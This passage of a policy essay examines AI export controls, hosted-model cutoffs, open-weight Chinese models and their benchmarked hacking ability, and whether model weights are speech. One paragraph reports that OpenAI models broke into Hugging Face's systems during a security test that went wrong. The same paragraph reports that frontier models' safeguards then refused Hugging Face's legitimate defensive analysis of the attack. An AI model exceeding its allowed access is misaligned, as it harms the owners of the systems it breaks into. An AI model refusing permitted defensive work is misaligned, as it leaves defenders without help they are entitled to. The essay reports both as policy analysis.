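The cutoff in June lasted 12 working days for most foreign customers. If losing the model cost each of the ministry's staff an hour a day, and an hour was worth $25, the ministry would have lost:

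2,000 × 12 × $25 = $600,000

By this measure, the ministry's own machines would pay for themselves only if it expected a cutoff about once a year. Even this measure overstates the loss, because the order covered only two models and the ministry could have switched to an older Claude model or one from OpenAI the same afternoon. Buying its own machines as insurance would make sense only if it feared a much broader or longer cutoff, perhaps in a serious dispute between Brazil and the United States.

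Secrecy is a better reason to buy locked weights. If the ministry can't let the tax investigations leave its building, it can't use a hosted model for them, whatever the price. A sensible plan would be to run an open model on site for those files and use a hosted one for everything else. If the hosted service stopped, staff could fall back on the open model, though with less capacity. Locked weights make sense mainly if the open models aren't good enough for the sensitive work.

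### Influence and dependence

The American government wants foreigners to use American models, and hosting lets them do so without getting the weights. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Bertuzzi quotes, aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". Foreign sales help pay for the next model, and foreign programmers who learn to use American tools are likely to stay with them. Hosting also lets a company cut off a hostile customer, which it could not do after selling a copy of the weights.

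In Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promotes the Abu Dhabi site as a way to develop AI within "democratic rails". Because the UAE is a federation of monarchies, any democratic constraints would have to come from the American companies and their government. The American case is that a country that can't obtain the best models from the United States may get good ones from China, with no American influence over how it uses them.

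Customers object that the same influence can be used against them. SecurityWeek quotes Zach Meyers of the Brussels research group CERRE as saying that a country cut off from advanced models could be "in an extremely vulnerable position". The danger grows as officials stop practising the work a model does for them. A tax office that has used a model for five years may no longer have enough people who can read the files without it.

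The government restored access within three weeks, but foreign customers had no say in that decision and no published standard by which to predict it. Americans usually reply that the order was brief and had a specific cause. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI also reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers for its next model. A foreign bank may therefore depend on American officials even when no order is in force.

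A stronger reply is that most customers have no better option. The same review reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that many national models are adapted from American or Chinese ones. The UAE's K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Nearly all of these national projects also need NVIDIA's chips. A country can spend heavily on independence and end up with a weaker model that still relies on foreign suppliers.

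This reply works better for chips and future models than for a copy that a customer already has. Singapore may depend on Alibaba for the next Qwen model, but Alibaba can't take back weights that Singapore has already downloaded. Many public services could manage with last year's model during a crisis. Customers can therefore get useful protection without matching the frontier if they download an open model, buy the machines to run it and practise switching over before they need to.

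Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls on deployed models push other countries towards Chinese open models. They offer little evidence that this has happened on a large scale, but the incentive is real, and it puts the two American aims in conflict. The government gains influence from hosting only while foreigners are willing to depend on hosted models, and each sudden cutoff gives them a reason to depend on them less.

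Washington could ease this conflict by limiting its own freedom to cut off access. It could publish the grounds for a cutoff, give allied governments 30 days' notice except in an emergency, and exempt hospitals and other essential services. Developers could offer allied customers locked copies with keys that stay valid long enough for the customer to find a replacement. The government would lose some leverage over its allies but keep its power to act quickly against everyone else. An allied ministry could then rely on an American model, knowing roughly how much warning it would get before losing access.

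## Published weights and the limits of control

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer cut off any user, friendly or hostile. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the company posted them on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models, along with some of the software for running Kimi K3 at scale.

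Publishing weights leaves a developer with less recourse than licensing them or having them stolen. A licensed customer has signed a contract, and the developer can sue a thief if it finds one. After publication, the developer doesn't know who has copies, and it has given all of those people permission to use the model. Taking down the download page affects only people who have not yet downloaded the weights.

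### Why the American rule exempted publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a legal reason to leave published weights out of its January 2025 rule, since its regulations generally don't cover published technology. But BIS writes those regulations and could have made an exception, as it did for some published encryption software.

There was also a practical reason not to control published weights, since BIS decides on a licence by looking at who will receive the item, and a published file has no particular recipient. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their users' identities, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

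BIS also expected open models to help small companies and researchers, and many American officials now see them as a source of influence abroad. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington treats advanced open models as geostrategically valuable. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they adapt one that someone else has published. The argument about influence is strongest if the leading open models are American, but by 2026 the strongest ones were Chinese.

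The exemption for published weights looked oddest inside China. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that if a Chinese company had trained a closed model above the threshold on controlled chips, it would have needed an American licence to give the model to another company in China, but not to publish the weights.

### How strong the open models are

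CAISI, the American government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with a method from school testing. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. According to CAISI (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The ratio of their odds is therefore:

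10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI rated the DeepSeek model level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, but DeepSeek had picked the benchmarks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included tests that developers could not see.

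In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The individual scores, in percent, vary a great deal by type of task:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
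| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |

The open models nearly match GPT-5.5 on exam questions but complete only about half as much of the hacking and programming work. A company might not notice the difference if it uses a model to answer science questions, but it would if it needs the model to rewrite a large program.

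Kimi K3 is larger than either, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. It ranked third in the world on one general index when it came out. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested only its hacking ability, where it did much less well. They gave it 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that let it run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, so the institutes think it could break into small, poorly defended systems by itself once it had a foothold.

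There is less evidence on Kimi K3's general ability. *On Kimi K3*, a post on the blog thezvi, estimated that it was at least four months, and probably six, behind the closed frontier. The post cited an unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index that was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. In Epoch's May comparison, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, open models were an average of 8 points behind on that index. Epoch AI compares this with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

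Moonshot has produced a newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December. EconoTimes is a little-known outlet, so this figure needs confirmation.

### How many people use them

Nobody can count the users of an open model, because a copy on a private server sends no reports to its developer. Published figures mostly cover downloads or one service's traffic. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and that about 40 percent of new adapted models on Hugging Face are based on them. It also cites an American government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

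These counts overstate the number of users when one programmer's automated system downloads the same file hundreds of times, and understate it when a company downloads a model once and gives it to 10,000 employees. The share of adapted models is probably a better sign of influence, because somebody had to choose Qwen and adapt it.

Sources differ on what the figure of 61 percent for Chinese models on the routing service OpenRouter measures. The *National Law Review* calls it a share of all the tokens the service processes, while Graylin and Rosenwasser apply it only to the service's top models.

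CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022 but was still only $105 million in 2025. A popular open model can earn its developer very little, because other companies can host it and keep the money.

Developers with few chips may still find it worthwhile to publish their weights. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let companies with spare chips serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away.

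### Do American restrictions send customers to Chinese models?

Just Security argues that the United States probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress by shutting down its own open models, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese open ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser say much the same about restricting closed models.

In at least one clear case, a customer switched because an American model was unavailable for its work. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test that had gone wrong. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in house, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours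 rather than days.

Hugging Face switched because of the developers' own safeguards. It is American, so the June order on foreigners played no part in its choice. A government or developer that wants to prevent this sort of switching might do better to give defenders a reliable way past the filters than to change export law.

Price explains much of the wider shift. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* reports that American start-ups are adopting Chinese models to cut costs. They would have had the same reason to switch without Lutnick's letter.

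The June order is a poor test of whether restrictions push customers to Chinese models, because it took Fable 5 away from Americans and foreigners alike, and both could still use older Claude models or OpenAI's. OpenRouter could compare its weekly traffic to see whether Fable 5's users moved to Chinese models and stayed there after 1 July, but there appears to be no such published analysis. On present evidence, restrictions probably make some customers more likely to choose models they already had good reasons to consider.

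### Whether a weaker substitute is good enough

A government could accept losing some customers if the restriction still kept dangerous abilities from its adversaries. A translation agency in Lyon can quite easily replace Fable 5 with an open model, but a foreign intelligence service that wants new attacks on the Chrome browser can't, at least if Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws is a fair guide. The restriction would then serve its security purpose, even though most of the customers who left had never been a threat.

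Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* supports the first half of this reply. It judged Kimi K3 fairly unimpressive after a week of public use, especially at finding software flaws, and thought Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage. That may change, because a hacking unit denied access to Fable 5 can wait some months for an open model of similar ability. Even then, the delay gives defenders the preparation time that AISI describes.

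Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that open models could destroy the investment needed to build better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes are no threat if customers still pay for frontier models, and that if customers don't, those models weren't worth the price.

That reply is a little too simple, because a developer sells the same model to people with very different needs. Suppose routine work like summarising documents brings in 70 percent of its revenue and difficult programming brings in the rest. If the routine customers all leave for open models, the remaining 30 percent may not pay for the next training run, even though the programming customers value the model highly. These shares are invented, and developers don't publish real ones, so it is hard to say how serious this danger is. But it is mainly a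 commercial problem, and export control is poorly suited to protecting a company's profits.

### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

Kimi K3's release intensified the argument in Washington. In July, according to Uren, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be options. Ball doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

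Another proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out such chips, so both gain when more people use these models.

Tech Policy Press agrees with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, like everyone else. This position separates two complaints that officials often combine, dangerous abilities and stolen answers. A rule about dangerous abilities should apply equally to a model from California. The government should punish a company that steals answers, but banning the finished model would also hurt American users who did nothing wrong.

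### Where control is still possible

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are chips, hosting companies, model developers, and the decision to publish.

Kimi K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Four H100 servers can't hold that much, so running the model takes at least five servers, or 40 chips. Few hobbyists have that many, but a Chinese company can rent up to 758 H100s abroad without an American licence, enough to run 18 copies of the model. Chip controls can therefore hold back a large public service, as Moonshot's chip shortage suggests, but not a small hacking unit.

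BIS has nevertheless concentrated on controlling chips. The November 2026 rule that removed the weights category tightened controls on chips themselves as well as on renting them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. This requirement is meant to stop Chinese designers from having chips made abroad, and it applies to physical goods that a factory can refuse to ship.

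Because Kimi K3 needs so much hardware, most users will probably rent access from a hosting company. A government could require hosts to check for hacking and keep filters switched on, whichever country the model came from. These rules would affect a criminal careless enough to rent access with a credit card, but not a state with its own servers. If the American rules were very strict, ordinary customers could move to a host in another country.

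The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, but it doesn't generally stop them from using something the company has given away. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 when its developer, Z.ai, was already on the list. Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding payments and other dealings, but the sanctions law exempts informational materials, which might include a free model. Either measure could make it harder for a Chinese developer to get chips and paying customers for its next model.

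The decision to publish is the last point at which anyone can keep a model's weights from spreading. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, so governments knew roughly how well the model could hack before the promised date. Only the Chinese government could have made Moonshot wait.

Semafor calls a ban on open models futile to enforce and recommends preparing for a world in which powerful ones are free and unguarded. This advice is sensible for models already published but less convincing for future ones, since only a few companies can train a model of this size and governments know who they are.

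### Beijing's draft and Chinese developers

China's draft controls of October 2026 may apply at this last point. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, the restrictions would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. A foreign company could therefore keep querying a model hosted in China even if the developer needed a licence to give that company the weights. The American order of June took the opposite approach by stopping foreigners from using a hosted model, while American law did not restrict the publication of weights.

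The ministry had reportedly been discussing tighter controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since at least July, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Also in July, President Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. Developers have a strong interest in making sure he keeps that commitment. Z.ai's product director said in 2025 that his company had to be open for now if it wanted people to use its models.

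It is hard to tell whether developers have hurried to publish models before the rules become final, but the draft has not visibly stopped them from publishing. EconoTimes was still listing Kimi K3.1 Pro among the strongest open models seven weeks after the ministry published the draft. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models later. Foreign users can keep every model they have already downloaded, but they would be unwise to count on later models being free.

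### Whether weights are speech

A US rule requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a First Amendment problem. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. Whether the licensing rule would be a prior restraint depends partly on whether weights are speech.

The closest precedents are the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. In *Karn*, the State Department let an engineer export a book containing encryption source code but not a disk with the same code. A federal judge in Washington upheld the decision in 1996 because the government was concerned with what the code could do, not with any idea it expressed. An appeals court later sent the case back without settling the question.

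In *Bernstein*, a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. An appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and applicants had too little access to the courts. But the court soon withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

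In *Junger*, a law professor wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 2000 an appeals court in Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does. It too sent the case back because the rules had changed. The cases therefore established First Amendment protection for source code in one part of the country, but never settled whether the encryption controls were lawful.

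First Amendment protection is harder to claim for weights than for source code. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* relied on the fact that programmers read source code, whereas nobody reads a trillion weights. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check and build on their work, an ordinary part of scientific discussion. A court might well decide that publishing weights is partly expression and partly the release of a working tool. It would then probably allow a restriction that served an important purpose and did not limit much more speech than necessary.

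If the government restricted a model because the model can break into computers, it could say that it was regulating a function. A restriction based on what the model writes about chemistry or politics would look much more like censorship.

The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to use Chinese models could still sue over a ban, since the court decided in 1965 that they have a right to receive foreign publications. In 2025 the court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership because of the danger that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning applies fairly well to a hosted Chinese service, but hardly to Kimi K3 on a disconnected server in Ohio, which sends no data to anyone.

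Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, agrees that it is unclear whether weights are speech and proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is good advice because a system with those protections might survive if courts later decide that weights are speech, and it will still have treated developers fairly if they decide otherwise.

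The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*. The censor must decide quickly, and to keep a film from being shown, it must go to court itself and prove its case. For weights, BIS might have 30 days to test a model after the developer gives notice, and the developer could publish on the thirty-first day unless BIS had persuaded a judge to stop it. The June order on Anthropic had none of these features.

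A short wait would also hurt an AI developer less than a newspaper, whose story may be worthless in a month. The developer can sell hosted access in the meantime, as Moonshot did for part of July. The wait would be harder for BIS, which would need to explain to a judge why a model is dangerous without describing in open court the attack it fears.
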